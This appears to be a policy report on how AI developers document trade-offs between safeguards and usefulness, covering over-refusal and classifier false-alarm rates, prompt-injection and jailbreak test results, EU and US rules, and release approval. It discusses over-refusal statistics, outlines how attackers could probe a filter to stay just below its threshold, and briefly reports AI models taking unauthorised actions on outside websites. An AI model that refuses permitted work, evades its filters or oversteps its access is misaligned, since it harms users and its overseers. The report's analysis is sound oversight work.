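In Anthropic's test of harmless requests across 16 sensitive policy areas and seven languages, Fable 5.1 refused none through the API and 0.34% (± 0.06) on Claude.ai. Anthropic ran the test without the classifiers it uses in production, so the result doesn't show how often the finished product rejects harmless requests.

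A model can refuse few harmless requests while the classifiers around it block many. In one test, Fable 5 refused 0.59% of harmless requests on Claude.ai, but Vals AI's results imply that its classifiers diverted at least 37.6% of the science questions in GPQA Diamond. The "very low rates of over-refusal" that Anthropic reported in the Fable 5 system card describe the model alone, so they are consistent with its warning to users at launch that the classifiers would block some harmless requests.

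Anthropic also doesn't say alongside these results whether ± 0.06 is a standard error or a confidence interval, or how many requests it used. The number of requests matters most for the 0% result. If a model refuses none of *n* independent requests, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which is 3% for 100 requests and 0.03% for 10,000.

According to two tables in the card, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests through the API without a system prompt, and to 99.53% on Claude.ai, which has one. Anthropic attributes the improvement to the safety instructions in that prompt. If that is right, the instructions prevented harmful help in 4.9% of harmful test cases and added refusals in 0.34% of harmless ones. This looks like a good trade, although the test didn't measure any effect on the quality of the answers.

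Anthropic shows its cyber classifiers' false alarms on defensive coding in a chart but gives no rates in the text. In the Claude Opus 5.5 card from 22 September, Anthropic describes a "temporarily wider safety margin" for cyber requests. The card's summary doesn't state how wide the margin is or when it should end.

### Capabilities with the safeguards on and off

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so Anthropic can measure how the classifiers affect performance by testing both. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult computing tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% without the safeguards and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with them. The 5.1-point difference is roughly twice its standard error, so the classifiers probably lowered the score, but by how much is uncertain.

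For most other tests, the card has a score for only one of the two models. Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 for the life-science tests, including SpatialBench Verified, where it scored 77.6%. The public can't expect that performance from Fable 5.1, which refused part of the benchmark when LatchBio ran it.

Some comparisons with older models also test one model with safeguards on and the other with them off. On Toolathlon, a test of office and research tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 77.8% with its classifiers on, and Opus 5 scored 80.6% with its classifiers off. The classifiers ended four of Fable's 324 attempts. Anthropic counted these as failures, which could account for up to 1.2 points of the 2.8-point gap. Another 11 attempts involved fallback, and its effect on the score is unknown.

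Anthropic trained Mythos 5.1 to refuse harmful requests, so even this model isn't a fully undefended baseline. The company also has a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which it used to test how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. The card's summary of ordinary capability tests has no scores for this version. If Anthropic published the helpful-only version's results on mathematics and coding, readers could estimate how much refusal training reduces the model's capability, though the two versions might differ in other ways. Outsiders can't run this comparison without Anthropic's help. OpenAI's safe-completion experiment came closer to a controlled comparison, but it used a research model rather than a released one.

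### Robustness tests and a side effect of fallback

The card has much more detail about robustness, including figures that help readers judge how hard testers tried to break the model. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak. In four sessions, testers eventually obtained a working exploit, but only with the help of a weaker model.

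Anthropic also reports how often prompt injections succeed with and without its probes, which check the output of an agent's tools for planted instructions. Gray Swan, another testing company, ran an automated attacker 200 times on each of 40 coding tasks. The attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 9.26% of attempts without the probes and 2.05% with them.

The results also showed that the cyber classifiers, a safeguard against one kind of attack, had exposed users to another by sending their requests to a model that was easier to manipulate. A test of the classifiers alone would have missed this. The classifiers had sent 95% of the requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Without the probes, attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 handled and on none of the 369 that Fable answered itself. When Gray Swan used a stronger attacker, 56.87% of attempts succeeded, again only through Opus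 4.8.

This doesn't prove that Fable alone would have resisted every attack. Gray Swan had trained the attacker on earlier Claude models, possibly including Opus 4.8, and the requests that triggered the classifiers may have been more dangerous than the rest. On a separate benchmark of 1,804 injection attacks, the attack success rate was 0.06% with fallback and 0.07% without it.

### The redacted safeguards report from 2025

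In May 2025, Anthropic published its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*, a redacted account of the safeguards it required for models that might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to the report, the internal version contains more detail on proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses. Anthropic also kept the details of its threat models internal.

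The public version nevertheless contains one of the clearest trade-offs that Anthropic has published, with before-and-after figures for the gain and one of the drawbacks. The company collected jailbreaks from earlier testing, had language models write variations, and retrained a classifier on them. The success rate of attacks from a later part of the same testing fell from 11% to 0.53%, while false alarms on the biology questions in GPQA rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another one to two hours.

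Anthropic described another trade-off without giving numbers. It said its production classifiers were smaller than the ones people had attacked in a public challenge and had a lower target for false alarms. It warned that the production system might therefore be less robust. The published report omits the target, so readers can't tell how far Anthropic lowered it.

Anthropic was more specific about the residual risk. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This is a forecast, but outsiders can check it.

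### The same questions for each document

The table compares the two Anthropic documents with an entry on the RobustBench leaderboard of image classifiers. Developers may have measured items marked "Not found".

| Question | Fable 5.1 system card (Anthropic) | 2025 safeguards report (Anthropic) | RobustBench entry (Bunzel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on harmless inputs | 0% and 0.34% refused without classifiers; cyber classifiers' false alarms in charts | 21.5% on GPQA biology after one retraining; production rate not found | Clean accuracy |
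| Test set for those errors | Subjects and languages described; number of requests not found | Named | Standard public test set |
| Uncertainty | Stated for most refusal rates | Not found | Not found |
| Ability with the defence on and off | Both for Terminal-Bench 4.0; only one for most tests | Not found | Hardened model only |
| Baseline | Same weights with fewer safeguards, for some tests | Classifier before and after retraining | Not found |
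| Computing cost of the defence | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Affected groups | Some subjects without classifiers; defensive coding in a chart | Biology questions | Not found |
| Version | Final model snapshot; classifier version not found | Release candidate; version number not found | Architecture, publication and year |
| Threshold | Not found | Lower false alarm target mentioned; figure not found | Not applicable; the track fixes the attack budget |

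Both language-model documents come from Anthropic, so the table can't show whether other companies disclose more or less. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* compares documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Samadi argues that outsiders should be able to follow a safety claim from the measured behaviour to the safeguard and the remaining risk. Without those links, even a candid document offers "only partial traceability to the decision record".

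RobustBench entries are easier to compare because the organisers run the same attack on every model in a track. They also record whether the developers used extra training data. The main gap is the lack of an undefended baseline, which Bunzel complained about.

A published baseline can be badly wrong. Bunzel reports that one hardened ResNet-18 had seemed 21 points more accurate than the undefended version. The gain disappeared when Bunzel corrected the undefended network's accuracy to 93.02%.

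### A complete trade-off record

*Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan) reports that Anthropic advises developers to measure both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones, report uncertainty, and document the test settings. A trade-off record would apply that advice to each defence separately.

The table fills in such a record for Fable 5.1's prompt injection probes, using the coding tests in the system card.

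| Field | What the record should contain | Published for the probes |
|---|---|---|
| Change | What the developer added or altered | Probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them |
| Threat model | What the attacker knows, can change and wants | Planted instructions; attacker trained on the same 40 tasks; 200 attempts per task |
| Baseline | The same system without this change | Probes off, other classifiers and fallback on |
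| Benefit | Attack success before and after | 9.26% to 2.05%; stronger attacker, 56.87% to 12.80% |
| Harmless work lost | False alarms and failed tasks, with the test set and uncertainty | Not found |
| Ability lost | Scores with the change on and off | Not found |
| Running cost | Added delay and computation | Not found |
| Worst-affected users | Results by subject, language or profession | Not found |
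| Version and settings | Model, defence, rules, threshold and dates | Final model snapshot with extended thinking; probe version and threshold not found |
| Alternatives | Other options tested and why the developer rejected them | Not found |
| Residual risk | Attacks that still work | At least one success in 18 of 40 tasks; stronger attacker, 36 of 40 |
| Approval | Who accepted the trade, on what conditions, and when they will review it | Not found |

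Anthropic has published nearly everything a reader needs to judge the benefit of the probes, but almost nothing about their drawbacks. Those drawbacks may be tiny, but nobody can sensibly approve or criticise the trade-off from the published figures alone, because the same benefit would easily justify interrupting one harmless task in 10,000 but not one in five.

Reporting the benefit also takes more than one number. If every attempt had an independent 2.05% chance of success, 200 attempts would break about 39 of the 40 tasks. The attacker broke only 18, so the successes must have been concentrated in certain tasks. A company whose work resembles those tasks gets much less protection than the average success rate implies. Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut successful attempts by more than three quarters but reduced the number of broken tasks only from 38 to 36.

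Developers also need to correct their published records. While preparing the Fable 5.1 results, Gray Swan discovered that some tests in earlier system cards were labeled "without thinking" even though the models had been allowed to think before answering. Anthropic disclosed the error and used corrected settings in the new card. The Claude Opus 4.5 card includes a dated list of changes, mostly typo fixes and clarifications. A similar list for classifiers would let customers see when a threshold or rule changed.

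### Whether to publish thresholds

If a developer publishes only that its classifier blocks everything scoring above a threshold of 0.7, customers don't know how many harmless requests score that high. They need the false alarm rate on a described set of harmless requests, preferably one that resembles their own work. Without it, they may notice a changed threshold only because the product has become worse.

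Attackers could make better use of the threshold. Someone with a copy or a good imitation of the classifier could adjust a request until it scored just below the limit, without alerting the developer. Detailed catch rates could also show attackers which subjects the classifier covers worst. Anthropic combines all categories of cyber harm in its coverage results for Fable 5.1, which hides any weak category from attackers but also from customers and critics.

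Secrecy gives limited protection because attackers can learn a lot by trying requests and seeing which ones the system blocks. Anthropic makes this assumption in its own testing, where an automated attacker can make 400 calls to the model and learns when a classifier blocks it. Secrecy still has some value because it makes attackers experiment, and each blocked attempt gives the developer a chance to notice them.

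False alarm rates are safer to publish, because they mainly describe what happens to harmless requests, and users discover the worst cases anyway. Attackers could infer from a sudden drop that a filter had become looser, but not how to get past it. Anthropic has already released one such rate, 1%, for a monitoring system described in Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. The system caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged. It doesn't block anything, so its false alarms matter less to users than those of the classifiers whose rates Anthropic leaves out.

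Developers could sensibly publish false alarm rates by subject, with dates and version numbers, and show thresholds and detailed catch rates only to auditors who agree to keep them confidential. The auditors could then publish their conclusions without the sensitive figures. Anthropic used a similar approach in October 2026, when it reported that its models had taken unauthorised actions on outside websites. It withheld the organisations' names and some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House.

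Controlled access only works if auditors can run the comparisons they need and report what they find. Outside evaluators already test Anthropic's models with and without harmlessness training. But according to the Fable 5.1 card, external evaluations must now run with Anthropic's blocking classifiers on, as a security measure. An auditor bound by that rule couldn't measure how much the classifiers reduce the model's usefulness. Confidentiality can also restrict developers as well as auditors. Anthropic needed its partners' permission to describe the two incidents missing from its alignment section.

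A developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file containing the classifier's thresholds, rules and other settings. The file would need to include a long random number, or attackers could guess likely settings and test them against the fingerprint. An auditor who later received the file could confirm that it had not changed since the developer published the fingerprint, but would still need evidence that the live system had used it.

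## What laws and standards require to be recorded

The EU's AI Act requires companies to document their decisions about trade-offs when they choose technical solutions. The rule covers only "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Developers of general-purpose models such as Claude Fable 5 have separate duties, which concern how well safeguards work and hardly cover the safeguards' drawbacks. California's and New York's laws on frontier models hardly cover these drawbacks either. Some voluntary standards go further.

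### Accuracy and resistance to attack in the AI Act

The Act places most of its duties on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. A customer that uses the system is called the deployer.

The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but the article sets no numbers, so a provider can't look up how many points of accuracy it may give up.

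The Act's use of "robustness" can also mislead a technical reader. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separates adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns inputs that differ from the training data for reasons other than an attack. Article 15 covers errors and faults under robustness but deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. A provider's robustness results could therefore consist entirely of tests on blurred or noisy images.

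The article also sets a stricter standard for faults than for attacks. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults, while defences against attack need only be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". This seems to let a provider choose a weaker defence if a stronger one would reduce accuracy too much. Under Article 9, the provider must also judge the residual risk acceptable and seek an appropriate balance between the measures it takes to meet the Act's requirements.

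### The trade-off clause in Annex IV

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before it sells the system and to keep it up to date. *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents. Under point 2(b), these include "the decisions about any possible trade-off made regarding the technical solutions adopted" to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

Suppose a company sells software that uses a language model to rank job applicants, and some applicants hide text in their CVs telling the model to put them first. After the company hardens the model, hidden text works 2% of the time instead of 30%, but the model's agreement with expert recruiters falls from 90% to 86%. (These figures are invented.) Article 15 requires both accuracy and resistance to attack, so the company has to document its decision to accept this trade-off.

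The Act is less clear about a defence that leaves accuracy unchanged but doubles the time needed to process each CV. The more natural reading of "any possible trade-off" includes this slowdown, but a company could argue that it made no trade-off in the Act's sense because speed isn't one of the requirements.

Even on that reading, the clause asks for decisions and not for the measurements behind them. The company could write that it "accepted a small loss of accuracy for better protection" and arguably comply. Other parts of the Act supply some of what a full trade-off record needs:

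| Part of a trade-off record | Closest duty for high-risk systems | What a provider could still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Design choices and cybersecurity measures (Annex IV, points 2(b) and 2(h)) | Very little |
| Threat model | Rationale and assumptions behind design choices (point 2(b)) | What the attacker knows and may change |
| Baseline | None | The undefended system's scores |
| Benefit | Test results and the metrics used (point 2(g)) | Attack success before hardening |
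| Harmless work lost | Trade-off decisions (point 2(b)); expected accuracy (point 3) | The size of the loss |
| Running cost | Hardware and computation the system needs (Article 13) | The share due to the defence |
| Worst-affected users | Accuracy for the groups on which the provider intends the system to be used (point 3) | Other groups, such as users in one profession |
| Version | System version and relevant changes (points 1(a) and 6) | Threshold changes that the provider considers irrelevant |
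| Approval | Test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons" (point 2(g)) | Who accepted the trade-off |

In the hiring example, an auditor could find out who vouched for the 86%, but not necessarily who decided that the 4-point loss was acceptable. The provider must also sign a declaration of conformity that gives the signatory's name and function. Because that signature covers compliance with the Act as a whole, it is poor evidence that the signatory considered this trade-off.

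### What customers and authorities see

Deployers receive instructions for use instead of the technical documentation. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires these instructions to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and "which can be expected". They must also cover known circumstances that could affect those levels and, when appropriate, performance for particular groups. An employer who buys the hiring software would therefore learn that it is 86% accurate, but the article does not require the provider to mention the earlier 90%.

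Technical documentation goes to national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that assess whether products comply. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider does this assessment itself, so it's possible that nobody outside the company will read its trade-off decisions unless an authority asks for them.

### Logs, responsibilities and retention

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they run. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, while Article 18 requires them to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Because the logs can be deleted much earlier, an auditor two years after a release might have the false alarm rate that the company accepted but no traffic from that period to check it against. The Act also doesn't expressly require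 the logs to show which requests a filter blocked.

Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires a documented quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for complying with the Act. These must cover record-keeping, changes to the AI system, and testing before, during and after development. The quality management system must also include "an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of the management and other staff". A provider therefore has to record who is responsible for what, but the article does not require a named person to approve each trade-off.

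### The new dates and the exceptions

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, came into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed these duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

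A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Adversarial training might count as a significant design change, but moving a filter's threshold probably wouldn't. If adversarial training does count, providers of older systems would have a reason not to harden them, because they would then take on the full set of duties.

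Several exceptions narrow the rules further:

- The Omnibus moved machinery to a list of products to which most of the Act doesn't directly apply. A hardened place-recognition model in a warehouse robot might therefore never need an Annex IV file.
- For some other products, the Commission can limit the Act's requirements where existing product law protects people equally well.
- Systems that meet certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, automatically satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15. They still have to meet its accuracy and robustness requirements.
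- Small and medium-sized companies, and those somewhat larger, can provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form. How much they have to write about trade-offs will depend on how the Commission designs it.

The Omnibus also strengthened enforcement. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. It can inspect the provider's premises, copy its records, order it to keep documents and fine it for misleading answers. A developer that recorded little about a trade-off may therefore have to explain the decision in person, possibly years later.

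### The unfinished European standards

The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that does so is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers once the standards bodies have adopted it and the EU has cited it in its Official Journal (CMS, *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*). These standards are late, and a draft of the Omnibus from the Council of the EU (2026) mentions the delay among the lessons from applying the Act so far.

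The draft quality management standard, CEN/CLC JTC 21's *prEN 18286* (2025), went out for comment in October 2025. It comes closer than the Act to requiring an approver, because the company must assign "the approval of the risk control measures" to a specific role. If someone changes a document, the original approver or another person with the relevant background information must approve the new version.

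The draft would also make it harder to adjust acceptance criteria to fit the results, because test plans must include numerical limits or other verifiable criteria, like the 5-point limit Kira and colleagues set for their place-recognition models. The system's requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity must not conflict with each other. The hiring company couldn't demand both 90% accuracy and 2% attack success if no available model achieved both. Before release, it would have to choose compatible targets and document its review of the requirements.

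For filters, the rules on versions and changes matter more. The provider must be able to link each version of a system to its documentation, and the draft recommends also recording the versions of the system's components. Providers can also describe changes in advance, with tests and limits for each. A company could use this to approve a range of thresholds for a safety classifier instead of a single threshold, so that it could respond quickly to a new attack by adjusting the threshold within that range.

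CEN/CLC JTC 21 defines quality as meeting legal requirements and notes that this differs from ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, which includes customers' expectations. Under this definition, a product whose filter blocks many harmless requests has no quality problem if it meets the legal requirements, even if customers are dissatisfied.

### General-purpose models

A chat assistant isn't automatically a high-risk system, so the trade-off clause usually doesn't apply to its filters. The developer of the underlying model has duties under Articles 53 and 55, which have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

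Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, the developer must keep technical documentation of the model's training, testing and main design choices, with the reasons for those choices. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them against attacks, document the tests, and assess and reduce the risks. Their technical documentation must also describe any changes they made to the models through alignment training and fine-tuning.

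None of these provisions repeats Annex IV's wording about trade-offs. The law doesn't expressly require developers to record the loss from refusal training or the over-refusal rate, though a developer could reasonably include the loss among the reasons for a design choice, or count a high over-refusal rate as a limitation that other companies need to know about.

The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, requires signatories to publish or submit much more about protection than about its drawbacks. They must write a framework for managing the risks and give the AI Office a report on each model, covering its safeguards, their limitations and the reasons for releasing it. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, such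 as jailbreaks. Signatories must also allocate responsibility for systemic risk at several levels, including senior management.

The chapter uses "safety margin" differently from Anthropic's account of Fable 5, to mean an allowance for uncertainty when a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. A developer could therefore explain its margin in full without reporting how many harmless requests its classifiers block.

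A regulator who sees only the benefits of a safeguard will tend to prefer the strictest setting, even when the extra protection is tiny. The argument for leaving drawbacks out of the required records is that developers already have a commercial reason to measure refusals, since customers notice them and can switch to a competitor, whereas the victims of a biological attack may never have been customers. But customers can't respond to drawbacks they can't see, such as Fable 5's limits on AI development, which were hidden at launch.

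### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and how they decide before release whether their safeguards are adequate. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises these assessments.

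The developer has to explain why its safeguards are good enough, but doesn't have to report how many harmless requests they block or how much they reduce the model's abilities. The rule on redactions would still help an auditor. A developer that removes sensitive details from a published document must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full information for five years. If it had chosen to include false alarm rates and thresholds in the document, it would have to keep those figures even after redacting them.

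New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, normally within 72 hours. Over-refusal doesn't count as such an incident, no matter how many users it affects.

Independent auditors will have a larger role. California passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, and Illinois SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. These audits will cover the trade-off between hardening and its costs only if their criteria include it. If an auditor checks whether a company followed its published safety framework, and the framework doesn't mention false alarms, the company could pass every year without measuring them.

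### Voluntary standards

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, covers more of the trade-off than the state laws do. It advises organisations to document a system's expected benefits and its potential costs, including non-monetary costs that result from errors or from the way the system works. Lost accuracy and blocked requests both fit this description. When characteristics such as security and accuracy conflict, organisations should resolve the trade-off openly and be able to justify the result. They should also document the residual risk, and senior executives should take responsibility for decisions about risk, though the framework doesn't require a signature.

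NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks is more specific about the evidence. Vassilev and colleagues recommend testing each new defence for attributes such as accuracy and robustness together, and plotting the results to compare defences. They also recommend that researchers try to break their own defences, and acknowledge that these steps make testing more expensive. The taxonomy has no legal force, and its front matter describes NIST's guidance as voluntary.

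ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation, and outside certifiers can check whether an organisation meets them. It is the clearest of these standards on approval, requiring designated managers to approve the plan for treating risks and accept the residual risks (those that remain after treatment). But this approval doesn't cover the usefulness lost in reducing risk. A manager could follow the standard and accept a filter's tiny residual risk even if the filter blocks half of all harmless requests.

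The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to test the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods, and Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. If a trade-off record named the method used, an outsider would find it easier to repeat the test. The series doesn't cover who should approve the result.

A contract can make a voluntary standard binding. For example, a hospital could require its suppliers to have ISO/IEC 42001 certification and also to report false alarm rates on medical questions.

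### The documentation duties compared

| Instrument | Status | Who is bound | What they must record | Named approver for the trade-off | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Binding | Providers of high-risk systems | Trade-off decisions, tests, accuracy and changes | No, but responsible persons sign test reports | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Binding | Providers of high-risk systems | Expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, in the instructions for use | No | Same dates |
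| AI Act, Articles 12 and 17–19 | Binding | Providers of high-risk systems | Logs for at least six months; documentation for ten years; staff responsibilities | No, but responsibilities must be in writing | Same dates |
| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Binding | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk | Design choices and evaluations; attack tests for systemic risk | No | 2 August 2025 |
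| Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | Risks, safeguards, their limitations and reasons for release | No, but companies allocate responsibility for risk | July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Binding | Mainly large frontier developers | Risk framework and a report on each new model | No | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding | Large frontier developers | Risk framework and safety incidents | No | 1 January 2027 |
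| prEN 18286 | Draft; voluntary even if adopted | Providers that choose to follow it | Acceptance limits, versions and reviews of changes | A specific role approves risk controls | No presumption of compliance until cited in the Official Journal |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Advice | Nobody | Benefits, costs and residual risk | No, but executives should take responsibility | January 2023 |
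| NIST taxonomy (Vassilev and colleagues) | Advice | Nobody | Accuracy and robustness, tested together | No | March 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary unless a contract requires it | Organisations that adopt it | Risk assessments, treatment plans and residual risk | Designated managers accept residual risk | 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Voluntary unless a contract requires it | Organisations that adopt it | Robustness tests and methods | No | 2021 (part 1) and 2023 (part 2) |

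## Who approves the trade-off, and on what evidence

Few of the laws and standards require a named person to approve a trade-off, so developers mostly follow procedures they wrote themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a procedure for deciding whether a powerful model is safe enough to release. All three procedures call for evidence that safeguards work, but none clearly requires the approver to see how many harmless requests those safeguards block.

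### Three release procedures

| | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who prepare a safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | A corporate governance body |
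| Who can object | Staff, the board, a trust and outside reviewers | A board committee, which can reverse decisions | Not specified |
| Written record | Risk Report, internal feedback and the decision | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Safety case |
| Must the approver see a safeguard's drawbacks? | Not expressly | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| Does a new classifier threshold need fresh approval? | No; noteworthy changes go into a later report | Only if it makes the existing reports inapplicable | Not specified |

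Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The company's experts draft a Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release plans can go ahead. They then send the report, the criticism and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

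These steps apply to Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months, not to each release. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a risk analysis, but the policy doesn't set out the same drafting and approval steps for that analysis. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving "relevant" deployment decisions.

Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. The trust can demand an outside review. Otherwise, a review is compulsory only if the public report leaves out important information and covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, judging by the models it expected to build.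 A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. The announcement alone may therefore not have made an outside review compulsory.

The rules also change often. Anthropic issued five versions of them between February and July 2026, and UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was considering another update in November.

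Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, to meet California's SB 53. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the framework weaker than the policy and complains that it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If he is right, California can't use the framework to enforce the policy's approval steps for those models.

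OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a committee of senior staff. Under the April 2025 framework, which OpenAI said in August 2026 it would revise, the group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership accepts or rejects them. Leadership can also decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

Staff at Google DeepMind write a safety case, an argument that they have reduced the severe risks from a model to an acceptable level. A governance body must find this argument adequate before the model's general release. The company's February 2025 framework mentions several internal councils that could do this, but it doesn't make clear which one would approve a particular model.

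### Benefits of the model, but not costs of the safeguard

Anthropic's Risk Reports have to cover each model's safeguards, how effective they are, the risk that remains, and whether the model's benefits justify that risk. A badly designed filter can pass that last test. Suppose two filters leave the same risk, but one blocks 1% of harmless biology questions and the other blocks 40%. An approver could accept either one if the model's benefits still justified the risk.

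The policy also sets a minimum for protection but no maximum for false alarms. Anthropic promises to keep classifiers for chemical and biological weapons "at least as robust as" its first Constitutional Classifiers. The policy comes closest to weighing a safeguard's downsides in a promise about competitors. Anthropic will try hard to match another developer's protection if it is significantly better and Anthropic could adopt it for similar or less effort or expense.

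OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar gap. Its safeguards reports cover the possible routes to severe harm, the protections against each, how well they work and what risk remains, but not over-refusal or computing expense. Google DeepMind acknowledged in its framework that stronger protections can slow innovation and reduce access, but it doesn't require measuring either effect.

The people who build filters measure these drawbacks. Sharma and colleagues, for example, limited false alarms before choosing a classifier's operating point. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report lists "impact on legitimate user experience" as one of four factors in choosing how to respond to a new jailbreak. So the figures often exist, but under these procedures the approver sees them only if somebody decides to include them.

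### Changing a filter after release

Anthropic can often adjust its classifiers to fix a vulnerability within one to ten days, according to the same safeguards report. The Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't require new approval for such a change. Anthropic has to track noteworthy changes to its safeguards and report them, generally in the next Risk Report, which could be months away. It also has to make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk.

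That last rule restrains Anthropic only when it loosens a filter. Tightening a filter could block thousands more harmless requests, but the rule would allow it because the risk of misuse wouldn't rise. Of the two Fable 5 retunings, the narrower biology classifier in August could have increased risk, while the stricter cyber classifier before the July relaunch mainly inconvenienced users. It isn't clear that the policy covers the cyber classifier, because the policy's table of dangerous capabilities has no entry for cyberattacks.

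OpenAI's 2025 framework applies again when the company changes a model's deployment so significantly that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Removing a filter would probably qualify, while moving its threshold slightly probably wouldn't. The framework doesn't specify exactly which changes qualify.

### Effective challenge in banks

Banks have used models to approve loans and price investments for decades, and a bad model can lose them a lot of money. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency published guidance on managing this risk, known as SR 11-7. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get them fixed. They need three things:

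- incentives to find problems, which usually means that they neither built the model nor benefit from its approval;
- enough competence to understand it;
- enough influence to make the bank act on what they find.

A validation team with these qualities checks whether the model's design makes sense, monitors it in use and compares its predictions with what happened. Material changes to the model also need validation.

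The AI companies' procedures provide parts of this. OpenAI's advisory group presumably has the competence, but its influence depends on leaders who can overrule it. Anthropic's outside reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, which helps with incentives, but they can only criticise a report, not stop a release. Anthropic's board and trust have more influence, though they normally receive the Risk Report after the chief executive has approved it.

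Banks also have a reason to look at both kinds of error, because they lose money when a loan model rejects too many good customers or accepts too many bad ones. In an AI company, the safety team may answer for successful attacks while the product team hears the complaints about refusals. A validator who reports only to the safety team has little reason to object that a filter is too strict. The validator's job should therefore explicitly include checking the undefended baseline and the false alarm rate.

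### Approving a range of changes in advance

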